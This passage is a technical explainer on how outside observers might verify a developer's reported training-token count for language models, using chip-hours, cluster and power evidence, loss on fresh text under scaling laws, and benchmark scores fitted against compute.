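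It might not have, because chips running a mixture-of-experts model hold different parts of the network and constantly send tokens to one another, which is slower over the H800's links. Some of the arithmetic also stayed in higher precision. The reported hours are plausible for 14.8 trillion tokens, but on their own they don't rule out a total well above that.

### When a developer gives hours but no token count

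OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million H100-hours for the larger of the two open-weight models but describes that model's data only as "trillions of tokens".

Epoch AI's standard method is to use the developer's published figure for training compute if there is one, and otherwise to estimate it from either the model's size and data or the hardware and training time. For the hardware estimate, it multiplies the chip's peak speed in the number format used by the number of chips, the training time and the utilization. If the developer doesn't report utilization, Epoch AI estimates it from similar models of the same period.

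With BF16 and 40% utilization, this method gives

(2.1 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 = 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

for gpt-oss-120b. The model has 5.1 billion active parameters, so dividing by 6N gives about 98 trillion tokens. In FP8, the same calculation gives almost 200 trillion. Both figures are far above any count reported for a comparable model.

Low utilization is the more likely explanation. At the 14% utilization implied for Llama 3.1 8B, the calculation gives 34 trillion tokens in BF16, and at 6% it gives 15 trillion. Models with so few active parameters are hard to run efficiently because the chips spend much of their time moving data. The hours appear in the card's section on pretraining, but "training run" could also include reinforcement learning, in which chips generate text and do much less arithmetic per second.

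Comparing the two gpt-oss models removes some of this uncertainty. OpenAI says the smaller one, with 3.6 billion active parameters, took almost ten times fewer hours. If both ran at the same utilization, the larger model processed about seven times as many tokens. Anyone who assumes that both models processed the same number of tokens would need to explain why the larger one ran at about one-seventh of the smaller one's utilization.

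Epoch AI's compute estimates have wide margins. Its database labels a record "confident" if the figure is accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. For a model of known size, even a "confident" estimate that implies 15 trillion training tokens is compatible with anything from 5 to 45 trillion. The observer should also read the notes on each record, because Epoch AI may have calculated the compute from the developer's token count, which would make it circular to check the count against that estimate.

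### Hiding a threshold crossing

The hardware ceiling can help determine whether a model has crossed a legal compute threshold, such as the European Union's 10²⁵ operations. A 70-billion-parameter model crosses that line at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 70 × 10⁹) = 23.8 trillion tokens.

Suppose a developer trains such a model on 30 trillion tokens but reports 15 trillion. The reported count implies 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, while the true figure is 1.26 × 10²⁵. At 35% utilization in BF16, the extra 15 trillion tokens would take about 5 million H100-hours, as many as the reported ones. At $2 per hour, a typical price according to Epoch AI, the extra training would cost about $10 million.

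If the developer truthfully disclosed all 10 million hours, the reported count would imply utilization of 17.5%. This is low for a model of that size, but higher than the 14% for Llama 3.1 8B. The observer would have reason to ask what else the chips did, but no proof of a crossing.

The method works better for showing that a model stayed below the threshold. At 50% utilization, reaching 10²⁵ operations takes 5.6 million H100-hours in BF16 or 2.8 million in FP8. If reliable records show that the whole run took 2 million hours, the model almost certainly stayed below the threshold, whatever its size and token count. The exception is a model that started from someone else's weights, because the earlier training took place on other chips.

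### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a rare figure for the training compute of closed models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports this. Many used "considerably less", according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same statement on X, and backslashN notes a clarification there that the figure includes post-training.

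Anthropic does not publish the number of parameters or training tokens for Claude, so this limit constrains only the product of the two. A model with 100 billion active parameters could have processed up to 167 trillion tokens within 10²⁶ operations, and one with 450 billion could have processed up to 37 trillion. The limit also covers only "most" models, and Anthropic did not list which ones stayed below it.

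Even so, the disclosure showed how uncertain outside estimates had been. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov revised his guess for the Claude Opus 4 series. He had guessed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens and 3 × 10²⁶ operations. His new guess is about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens and 7 × 10²⁵ operations. One sentence from the developer led him to cut his estimate of the token count by about two-thirds.

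We also can't infer much from the limit about how much compute Anthropic uses overall. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan also said compute is perhaps still the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need large amounts of it. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilization in BF16 takes about 70 million H100-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 per hour. That is 1.4% of the quarter's spending, so doubling the length of such a run would not noticeably change the total.

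### Clusters, power and calendar time

Chip-hours reported by a developer are not independent evidence for its token count. A developer that leaves out a third of the tokens can also leave out a third of the hours, and the implied utilization will stay the same. DeepSeek, for example, reported 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying that rate by its 14.8 trillion tokens gives the 2.66 million hours it reported for pretraining. This shows that DeepSeek's arithmetic is consistent, but a false token count could have produced an equally consistent total. The hours can be used to check the token count only if they come from someone else or an outsider has verified the logs.

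Satellite images can help an observer estimate the size of a cluster. Epoch AI used images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, along with another organization's estimate, to put the cluster for one large OpenAI training run at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low figures gives 86 million chip-hours, and the high ones give 396 million. If 86 million chip-hours were enough for 15 trillion tokens, 396 million would be enough for almost 70 trillion, before any allowance for utilization. With estimates this coarse, an observer could detect a run several times larger than reported, but not one 20% larger.

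Electricity use can show when a large run was under way. The H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3 draw up to 700 watts each, so 16,384 of them draw up to about 11.5 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. In a passage Willison quotes, Meta reported that power use across the data center could change by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of chips paused or resumed together. A utility company could use such swings to estimate when a job started and stopped, but not to tell which model the chips were training or whether they were training one large model or several smaller ones.

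Calendar time sets another limit. The 30.84 million chip-hours Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B would take at least 78 days on 16,384 chips. The training data ended in December 2023 and Meta released the model in late July 2024. In those nearly seven months, the same cluster could have delivered about 2.6 times the reported hours. This limit is almost useless for the 8B model, whose entire reported training would take less than four days on that many chips.

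Total spending is an even less reliable guide to how much compute a single training run used. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, although the company's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of that compute goes to experiments that never become part of a released model.

Rental records can be more precise. Suppose a cloud provider's invoices show that a developer rented 2,048 H100s for 60 days, or about 2.9 million chip-hours. The developer says it trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in BF16. At 50% utilization, the chips could have processed at most 12.5 trillion tokens, so at most 2.5 trillion could be unreported. FP8 would double the maximum to 25 trillion, so the observer would also need evidence of the number format. The invoices would also have to cover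 every chip the developer used, which is hard to establish when a developer can rent from several providers.

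## Estimating the count from loss on fresh text

Hardware records help only if the developer or a supplier shares them. If the model's weights are open, an observer can instead measure how well it predicts new text, then estimate how many training tokens a model of that size would need to match that performance.

### The loss formula

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training. Researchers obtain one by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. The best-known form comes from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla:

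L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the parameter count and D the token count. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. For example, many words could reasonably follow "She ordered a". A/N^α is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on limited tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

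Epoch AI refitted the formula to 240 of DeepMind's training runs, which it reconstructed from the positions and colors of points in a published chart. It obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, these constants give

L = 1.817 + 0.173 + 0.032 = 2.022 nats per token.

Only the last 0.032 depends on the token count. To estimate the count from a measured loss, the observer solves for D:

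D = (B ÷ (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

This direct version is almost useless for a large modern model because the standard error of E alone is 0.03, about as large as the whole data term at 15 trillion tokens. The constants are also specific to DeepMind's tokenizer and text, and E would be different on other text.

It is better to compare the model with a reference model whose token count is known, using the same text for both. If the two models also have the same size and similar training data, E and A/N^α cancel, which leaves

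D = (D_ref^(−β) − ΔL/B)^(−1/β)

D_ref is the reference model's token count, and ΔL is the reference model's loss minus the tested model's loss. If the models differ in size, the observer first subtracts from ΔL the part that A/N^α predicts.

### Measuring the loss

In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) applied a suitable procedure to 80 models, using text from July 2026. They collected newly published news, fiction, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the text in training. They removed very short and nearly identical documents and kept 500 in each of 14 categories. They shortened each document to fit within 3,584 tokens under all eight tokenizers they used, so that every model received the same text.

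The test needs a base model. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains that a fine-tuned model predicts replies to queries instead of arbitrary text. If the developer released only a chat model, its higher loss on ordinary text could hide any benefit from extra training tokens.

To compare models with different tokenizers, the observer has to convert the loss to bits per byte. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) gives the conversion:

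bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ ln 2)

At the 4.43 bytes per token given earlier for Qwen3.8's tokenizer on English web pages, a loss of 2.022 nats per token is 0.66 bits per byte. Tan and colleagues divide this by the 8 bits in a byte to get the compression rate, which they report as a percentage. Here it would be 8.2%.

The choice of documents adds noise. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* evaluated its models on about 2.6 million tokens and found a standard deviation of up to 0.0061 bits per byte, or 0.019 nats per token using the same conversion. The observer can reduce this noise by using more text and by comparing the two models document by document, since a difficult document raises the loss of both.

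### How much extra tokens change the loss

The table applies Epoch AI's constants to several token counts. The last column shows how an observer would interpret a loss 0.01 nats lower than expected.

| Reported tokens | Data term, B/D^β | Drop in loss from doubling the tokens | Count implied by a loss 0.01 nats too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 0.132 | 0.030 | 1.2 times as many |
| 1 trillion | 0.085 | 0.019 | 1.4 times |
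| 2 trillion | 0.066 | 0.015 | 1.6 times |
| 15 trillion | 0.032 | 0.007 | 2.8 times |
| 36 trillion | 0.023 | 0.005 | 4.8 times |

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, an error of up to 0.01 nats in the loss can give an estimate from 7 to 42 trillion. If a developer trained on 18 trillion tokens but reported 15 trillion, the extra tokens would lower the loss by only 0.002 nats (about 0.0007 bits per byte), which is far below the noise in an ordinary measurement.

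These figures depend on which published constants the observer uses. With DeepMind's original values, doubling from 15 to 30 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.013 nats, and a loss 0.01 nats too low implies 1.7 times as many tokens, rather than 2.8 times. Epoch AI traced part of the difference to DeepMind's fitting software, which stopped before finding the best values. Neither set of constants comes from runs this long, because DeepMind trained its models on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

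### A trial on models with known counts

Meta reported 2 trillion training tokens for Llama 2 7B and about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 8B. We can test whether the formula recovers the Llama 3.1 count by using Llama 2 as the reference. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* lists compression rates for both models on text collected in late 2026. The calculation below assumes 4.43 bytes per token and allows 0.011 nats for the difference in model size.

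| New text | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gap in nats per token | Estimated tokens for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 8.295% | 8.085% | 0.052 | 28 trillion |
| English fiction | 10.066% | 9.766% | 0.074 | 8,000 trillion |
| English Wikipedia | 7.909% | 7.574% | 0.082 | No solution |

The news result is at least the right order of magnitude, although assuming 4.0 bytes per token would change it from 28 to 17 trillion. The Wikipedia result has no solution because even unlimited training data would close only 0.066 nats of the gap. Something besides the number of tokens, such as better data, must have improved Llama 3.1. An observer who attributed the whole improvement to extra tokens would wrongly accuse Meta of failing to disclose a huge amount of training data.

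The method can also fail in the other direction. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B, yet the two have nearly the same average compression rate, 7.096% and 7.075%. Qwen3-8B does so much worse on news that the formula estimates only about 120 billion tokens for it. It does so much better on C++ code that no number of tokens would explain the gap.

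### Other causes of a lower loss

The quality of training data can matter more than its quantity. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) prepared 23 versions of a web dataset by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite parts of it. They trained more than 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. When they fitted the formula separately for each version, all five constants changed.

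For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, their fitted constants for ordinary web text predict a loss of 2.99 nats. If rewritten text in question-and-answer form makes up a third of the data, the predicted loss falls by 0.44 nats. A model trained on ordinary web text alone would need about 1.2 trillion tokens to reach that lower loss, so an observer who did not know about the rewriting would overestimate the token count about sixfold.

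The individual constants are less reliable than the predictions within the tested range. For one deduplicated dataset, the best fit puts E at 0.05 nats, which would make its text almost perfectly predictable. An observer therefore cannot reliably pick the version closest to a developer's description and extend its curve from 200 billion to 15 trillion tokens.

The choice of test text adds error. Ardalani and colleagues found that ranking filters by their fitted constants gave only partly the same order on different test sets. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts compression rate from model size alone. The compression rates of the 80 models typically differed from the curve by 0.293 percentage points across all text, but by 0.901 on encyclopedia articles. The smaller gap equals about 0.07 nats per token, or ten times the effect of doubling 15 trillion tokens. Differences in token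 count explain some of this scatter, but the formula predicts that loss drops by only 0.043 nats between 2 and 36 trillion tokens.

Models with more recent training data have an advantage on fresh text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) compared Meta's first LLaMA with Llama 2 on text from different dates. The two models performed about equally on text from October 2017 to January 2020. On text written after LLaMA's training data ended, LLaMA became much worse, while Llama 2 stayed steady until its training data ended in September 2022. The observer should therefore choose a reference model whose training data ends at about the same time as that of the model being tested.

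Architecture also matters, and its effect can depend on the length of the test documents. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, a recurrent model. A recurrent model keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of looking back at every token. RWKV7's compression rate was 0.067 points better than Qwen3's near the start of scientific papers but 0.367 points worse after the first 16 kilobytes. In bits per byte, the change between those two positions is about 15 times the effect of doubling a training set of 15 trillion tokens.

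For mixture-of-experts models, the observer also has to decide whether N counts all parameters or only those active per token. For a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, this choice changes the predicted loss by 0.14 nats. Epoch AI's constants do not establish which count to use, because they come from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

Better training methods can lower the loss without new data. *Parameter Golf* describes a 2026 competition in which participants spent six weeks improving very small models, starting from an OpenAI baseline. Without changing the data or the hardware, they reduced the loss from 1.2244 to 1.0565 bits per byte (14%). By comparison, doubling the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model from 15 trillion tokens to 30 trillion would reduce its loss by about 0.35%. Large developers have probably already found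 many of the easy improvements, but a small fraction of the 14% reduction would be enough to mislead an observer.

The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, also affects the final loss. Developers usually lower it toward the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Two models with the same size and token count can therefore finish at different losses if their developers used different learning-rate schedules, and the formula doesn't account for this difference.

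Repeated text has the opposite effect and leads the observer to underestimate the count. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla formula assumes no token is repeated in training. If a developer reaches 30 trillion tokens by passing twice through 15 trillion, the second pass usually teaches the model less than new text would, so the loss falls by less than the predicted 0.007 nats.

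### How accurately fitted laws predict

Even if an observer accounts for these differences, the scaling law has some error. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from the results of 485 published models in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. The best error they typically obtained was 4% of the loss. For the 8-billion-parameter example, that is 0.08 nats, more than twice the entire data term at 15 trillion tokens. Part of the error is unavoidable, because changing only the random starting weights could change the loss by up to 3.5% in the experiments they reviewed.

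They also tested whether an observer can borrow constants from other model families and adjust them using a few results from the new one. For OLMo, this method predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model with an error below 1%. For Meta's older OPT family, the error for the 175-billion-parameter model was 15% when they started from a 30-billion-parameter model and 37% when they started from an 8.7-billion-parameter one.

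Predictions are more accurate within one carefully controlled set of models. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted the formula to the smaller Chinchilla runs and predicted the loss of the larger ones with an average error of 1.34%. A more flexible curve reduced the error to 0.79%, or about 0.016 nats at a loss of 2. That is still more than twice the change in loss from doubling the training data from 15 trillion tokens.

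Predictions further from the data are much less certain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs, including Epoch AI's reconstruction of the Chinchilla data. For each set, they searched for constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Reporting only the best fit can therefore make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

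Most current models are trained on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla was, and the formula can still be accurate in this range. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models on three datasets. They predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens (640 per parameter) from small runs that used 1/300 as much compute. The prediction was accurate to within 0.7%.

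This accuracy is impressive for planning a training run, but less so for counting tokens. With Epoch AI's constants, an error of 0.7% would put the count for that model between 0.58 and 1.5 trillion tokens. Gadre and colleagues also controlled the training data and code, which an outsider usually cannot. When they trained models on filtered English web text and tested them on code, the predictions often failed. Llama 3 8B, at about 1,900 tokens per parameter, is well outside the range they tested.

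### When the method works

Loss is most informative when the reported count is small. If a developer trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens but reported 300 billion, the loss would be 0.030 nats lower than expected. With an error of 0.7%, or 0.016 nats, an observer could detect an excess of about 40% or more. For an 8-billion-parameter model reported at 15 trillion tokens, with the same percentage error, an observer could miss an excess of up to about fivefold.

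Comparing siblings, models of different sizes that the same developer trained on the same data, removes much of the uncertainty about data and methods. *Sheared LLaMA* (2023) used the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which Meta trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. When D is the same for every model, E + B/D^β is a single constant, so three models are enough to estimate that constant, A and α. Measuring the losses and fitting the curves took less than four hours on one A100, an older NVIDIA chip.

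To check a token count, the observer needs at least four siblings, because the first three are used up in estimating the three unknowns. If the fourth has a loss 0.01 nats below the curve at a reported 2 trillion tokens, the formula suggests that its developer trained it on about 3.1 trillion. If the siblings have different parameter counts, the observer has to estimate all five constants, which takes at least five models, and a test needs a sixth. Comparing siblings cannot reveal tokens that the developer left out of the count for every model, because the shared constant absorbs the effect.

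Intermediate checkpoints are better still, since they come from the same model. N does not change during the run, so the observer fits a constant plus B/D^β to the earlier checkpoints' losses and extends the curve to the reported final count. Choshen and colleagues found that the final loss is generally predictable from about a third of the way through training. They recommend ignoring the first 10 billion tokens, when the loss is erratic. Doing so reduced the error for some OPT and Pythia models from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%.

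If the final model's loss is well below the curve, the developer may have continued training after the last checkpoint without counting the extra tokens. Lowering the learning rate or switching to better data near the end can cause the same drop, so the observer needs to know when the developer did either. The observer also can't use checkpoints to detect a count that is wrong by the same factor throughout. If the developer labels every checkpoint with half its true token count, the curve fits equally well with a smaller value of B.

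## Comparing benchmark scores with reported compute

Benchmark scores are easier to obtain than loss because developers and leaderboards publish them for most models, including closed ones. If a developer also reports the numbers of parameters and training tokens, an observer can calculate the model's training compute and check whether it scores higher than others trained with the same compute. Unreported tokens are one possible reason for an unusually high score.

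### Fitting scores to compute

The observer collects many models with known scores, parameter counts (N) and token counts (D), calculates the compute for each as 6ND, and fits a curve of score against compute. Scores level off as they approach 100%, so the curve is S-shaped. Researchers usually straighten it by converting each score y to log-odds, ln(y ÷ (1 − y)), which is 0 for a score of 50% and 2.2 for a score of 90%.

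Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted this regression to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + residual

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test with ten options per question, and are adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. The period effect represents improvements that all developers shared, and the developer effect represents lasting differences between companies. The residual is what remains for the individual model. Any tokens that a developer left out of one model's count would raise that model's residual.

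Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Doubling the tokens also doubles the compute, which adds 0.789 × log₁₀ 2 = 0.24. A model at 50% would rise to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.24)) = 56%,

a gain of about 6 points. A model at 90% would gain only 2 points. If a developer trained on 18 trillion tokens but reported 15 trillion, a model at 50% would score about 1.6 points higher than expected.

An observer who knows N can also convert a residual into tokens:

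true count ÷ reported count = 10^(residual ÷ 0.789)

Suppose a developer reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The regression, fitted without that model, predicts a score of 40%, but the model scores 50%. The difference in log-odds is 0.405, which corresponds to 3.3 times the reported token count, or about 49 trillion tokens.

### How large an excess must be to stand out

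Models with accurate counts also land well above or below the curve, so this estimate is not yet evidence of undisclosed training data. Compute, period and developer together explain only 53% of the variation in scores. Among the ten main developers, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of the residuals used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. That range excludes lasting differences between developers, so it describes variation among models from the same company.

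If the residuals follow a normal distribution, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart. One standard deviation is then

log₁₀ 41 ÷ 2.56 = 0.63,

or a factor of about 4.3 in compute. The model in the example, at 3.3 times, is within one standard deviation. About one in five models with accurate counts would have a residual at least that large.

A model in the top 5% is at least 1.645 standard deviations above the curve, a factor of about 11. For a model with a reported 15 trillion training tokens, this is equivalent to more than 160 trillion. A developer who trained on twice the reported tokens would exceed this threshold only about 12% of the time, compared with 5% for a developer who reported accurately. If the observer tested all 122 models from the main developers, about six would exceed it by chance.

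Even these figures may overstate how well the test works. The regression counts all compute equally, but extra tokens may help less than extra parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, doubling either one doubles the compute, but the loss formula predicts a drop of 0.037 nats from doubling the parameters and only 0.007 from doubling the tokens. An observer who uses the average slope would then expect too large a gain from unreported tokens.

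The slope also varies with scale. When Mertens and colleagues split the main developers' models at the median compute, the slope was 1.10 for the smaller models and 0.47 for the larger ones. At a score of 50%, doubling the tokens would therefore add about 8 points to a small model but 3.5 to a large one. A 6-point excess in a large model would imply 3.2 times the reported tokens rather than twice as many.

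An observer who compared a new model only with old ones could mistake general progress for unreported tokens, because matching a late-2024 score with early-2023 methods took 7.5 times as much compute. The data end in March 2025, so anyone testing a model from late 2026 would have to refit the regression with recent models. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which use additional compute while answering, and 6ND does not include that compute.

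The main developers used compute between 2.3 times (DeepSeek) and about 60 times (Microsoft) as efficiently as small developers. Without a developer effect to adjust for these differences, an observer might attribute Microsoft's advantage to unreported tokens. But if a company leaves half the tokens out of every count, the adjustment also removes the effect of the omission, and no individual model stands out.

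Some of the 41-fold range probably comes from fine-tuning. Most models in the dataset are fine-tuned versions of others, and Mertens and colleagues usually assigned them the token count of the base model. Two versions with the same pretraining can therefore have very different residuals. Comparing only base models avoids part of this problem, but developers can also prepare a base model for particular benchmarks.

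### Training on the test task

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training on material that resembles the benchmark's task, even if the material contains none of the benchmark's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2024) measured how much this practice affects comparisons between models trained with equal compute. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

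They divided the models at November 2023, when developers' reports began to describe practices such as adding instructions and example answers to pretraining data. Then they fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × (1 if newer, 0 if older)

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, c is the compute at which models begin to exceed it, and α is how much accuracy improves with further compute. θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones with the same compute. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

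They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or 30 million tokens. For GSM8K they used about 600,000 math problems, or 200 million tokens. Each model went through the data three times. Older models improved much more than newer ones, which erased the newer models' lead on both benchmarks. On MMLU, newer models finished half a point behind, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

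Three passes through the MMLU material come to 90 million tokens, only 0.0006% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. Yet at the slope Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, a 7-point lead at 50% accuracy would look like the result of training on more than twice the reported tokens.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the lead deliberately by fine-tuning the older models on task data for one pass. The fine-tuned models then outperformed untouched copies by a margin similar to the newer models' earlier lead. Further fine-tuning both groups removed this advantage. This supports their explanation more directly than the first comparison, because both groups had the same pretraining.

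Changing the format of the questions gave the same result. In a cloze test, the evaluator doesn't show the model a list of options, but checks which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag in this format, but a large lead appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. When they changed MMLU from multiple choice to cloze, the lead disappeared. Much of the newer models' advantage was therefore skill at multiple-choice questions, which a developer can teach with few tokens, rather than broader knowledge.

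### Adding equal fine-tuning to the procedure

An observer with open weights can use the same correction to test a token count:

1. Choose several benchmarks, and gather base models from the same period whose parameter and token counts are reliable. Include the tested model but leave it out of the fit.
2. Fine-tune every model on the same task data. Try several learning rates for each, and choose between them with questions kept separate from the final test.
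3. Score all the models in the same way, with the same prompts and answer format.
4. Fit scores to reported compute, calculate the tested model's excess, and compare it with the scatter of the other models.

The learning rate in the second step needs care. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that their usual rate made some models worse, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so they used a lower one for those. Their fine-tuning runs took about 10,000 H100-hours in total, or $20,000 at $2 per hour, and testing took another 400 hours.

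This correction could make the test much more sensitive. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the older models' MMLU accuracy to log compute, the share of variation explained by compute (R²) rose from 63% to 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples. We can convert the remaining scatter into a factor of compute:

standard deviation in log₁₀ C = s × √((1 − R²) ÷ R²)

Here, s is the standard deviation of log₁₀ C across the models, which is about 0.87 for the older models listed. Before fine-tuning, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.67, so a model would need about 12 times its reported compute to stand out at the 5% level, close to the elevenfold figure for MMLU-Pro. After fine-tuning, the standard deviation falls to 0.20 and the threshold to about 2.1 times the reported compute.

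That twofold threshold is probably optimistic for current models. The older models were all trained on 4 trillion tokens or fewer, and many came from a few families trained in similar ways. Many current models also score too close to the top of MMLU for the test to separate them. The same fine-tuning worked less well on harder benchmarks. It reduced the newer models' lead by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, and the remaining lead was significant on both.

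The fine-tuning data may explain part of the remaining lead. Most of the fine-tuning questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the lead after fine-tuning fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. A lead that remains after fine-tuning may therefore mean only that the fine-tuning data did not match the test closely enough.

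The choice of training data can also change a model's benchmark score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small math model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

One proposed method needs no separate training set. It first applies reinforcement learning with one question whose answer is known. The model then trains on the benchmark's own questions without their answers, and is rewarded for matching the answer it gives most often. Changing the first question moved the MATH500 score by less than 1 point. After training on half the benchmark's questions, the model scored nearly the same on both halves, so the method did not merely fit the questions used for training.

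Wang and Heckel applied this method to several models that different teams had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All of them inherited its pretraining, so unreported pretraining tokens could not explain a large difference in scores. The fine-tuned versions outscored the original by an average of 27 points before the correction, but the gap nearly vanished afterward. Without the correction, an observer could have inferred a huge amount of hidden pretraining.

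One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead even after the correction. DeepSeek had trained it on answers from its much stronger R1 model. A lead that remains after the correction can therefore come from distillation, better data, a better architecture or an undeclared starting model. If the fine-tuning was adequate, simple familiarity with the task cannot fully explain the lead, but the lead does not show that the developer used more tokens than it reported.

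### Combining many benchmarks

An observer can use scores from several benchmarks to separate a model's general ability from its strength in one area. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analyzed 77 base models from 21 families using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, close to an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Two more, related to reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

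Within each family, this general score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. To put them on one scale, Ruan and colleagues calculate how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model:

log C_equivalent = (P − b) ÷ w

P combines the model's general, reasoning and programming scores, while w and b are the slope and intercept of the line fitted to Llama 2. If a developer reports using 7 × 10²³ operations to train a model that performs like a Llama 2 model trained with 2.8 × 10²⁴, its compute appears four times as effective as Llama 2's. The observer can then compare this ratio with those of the developer's other models. If those are all near 1.5, the ratio of four needs an explanation.

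Like the comparison of siblings' losses, this check can't detect a count that is wrong by the same factor for every model in a family. The models would still lie on a straight line with the same slope, and the observer would attribute their higher scores at the reported compute to better efficiency.

Differences in efficiency can come from test-task training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families followed nearly the same trend after equal fine-tuning, although Qwen had looked clearly superior before. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the correction to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement between the benchmarks' model rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring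 ties, two benchmarks would then rank a random pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%.

After the correction, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. The models' scores also matched their loss on ordinary text more closely. For base models, the loss measured before fine-tuning predicted the ranking afterward. The corrected scores can therefore supplement the loss test, since extra general text should improve both. The result comes from models with up to 14 billion parameters, so it may not hold for the largest ones.

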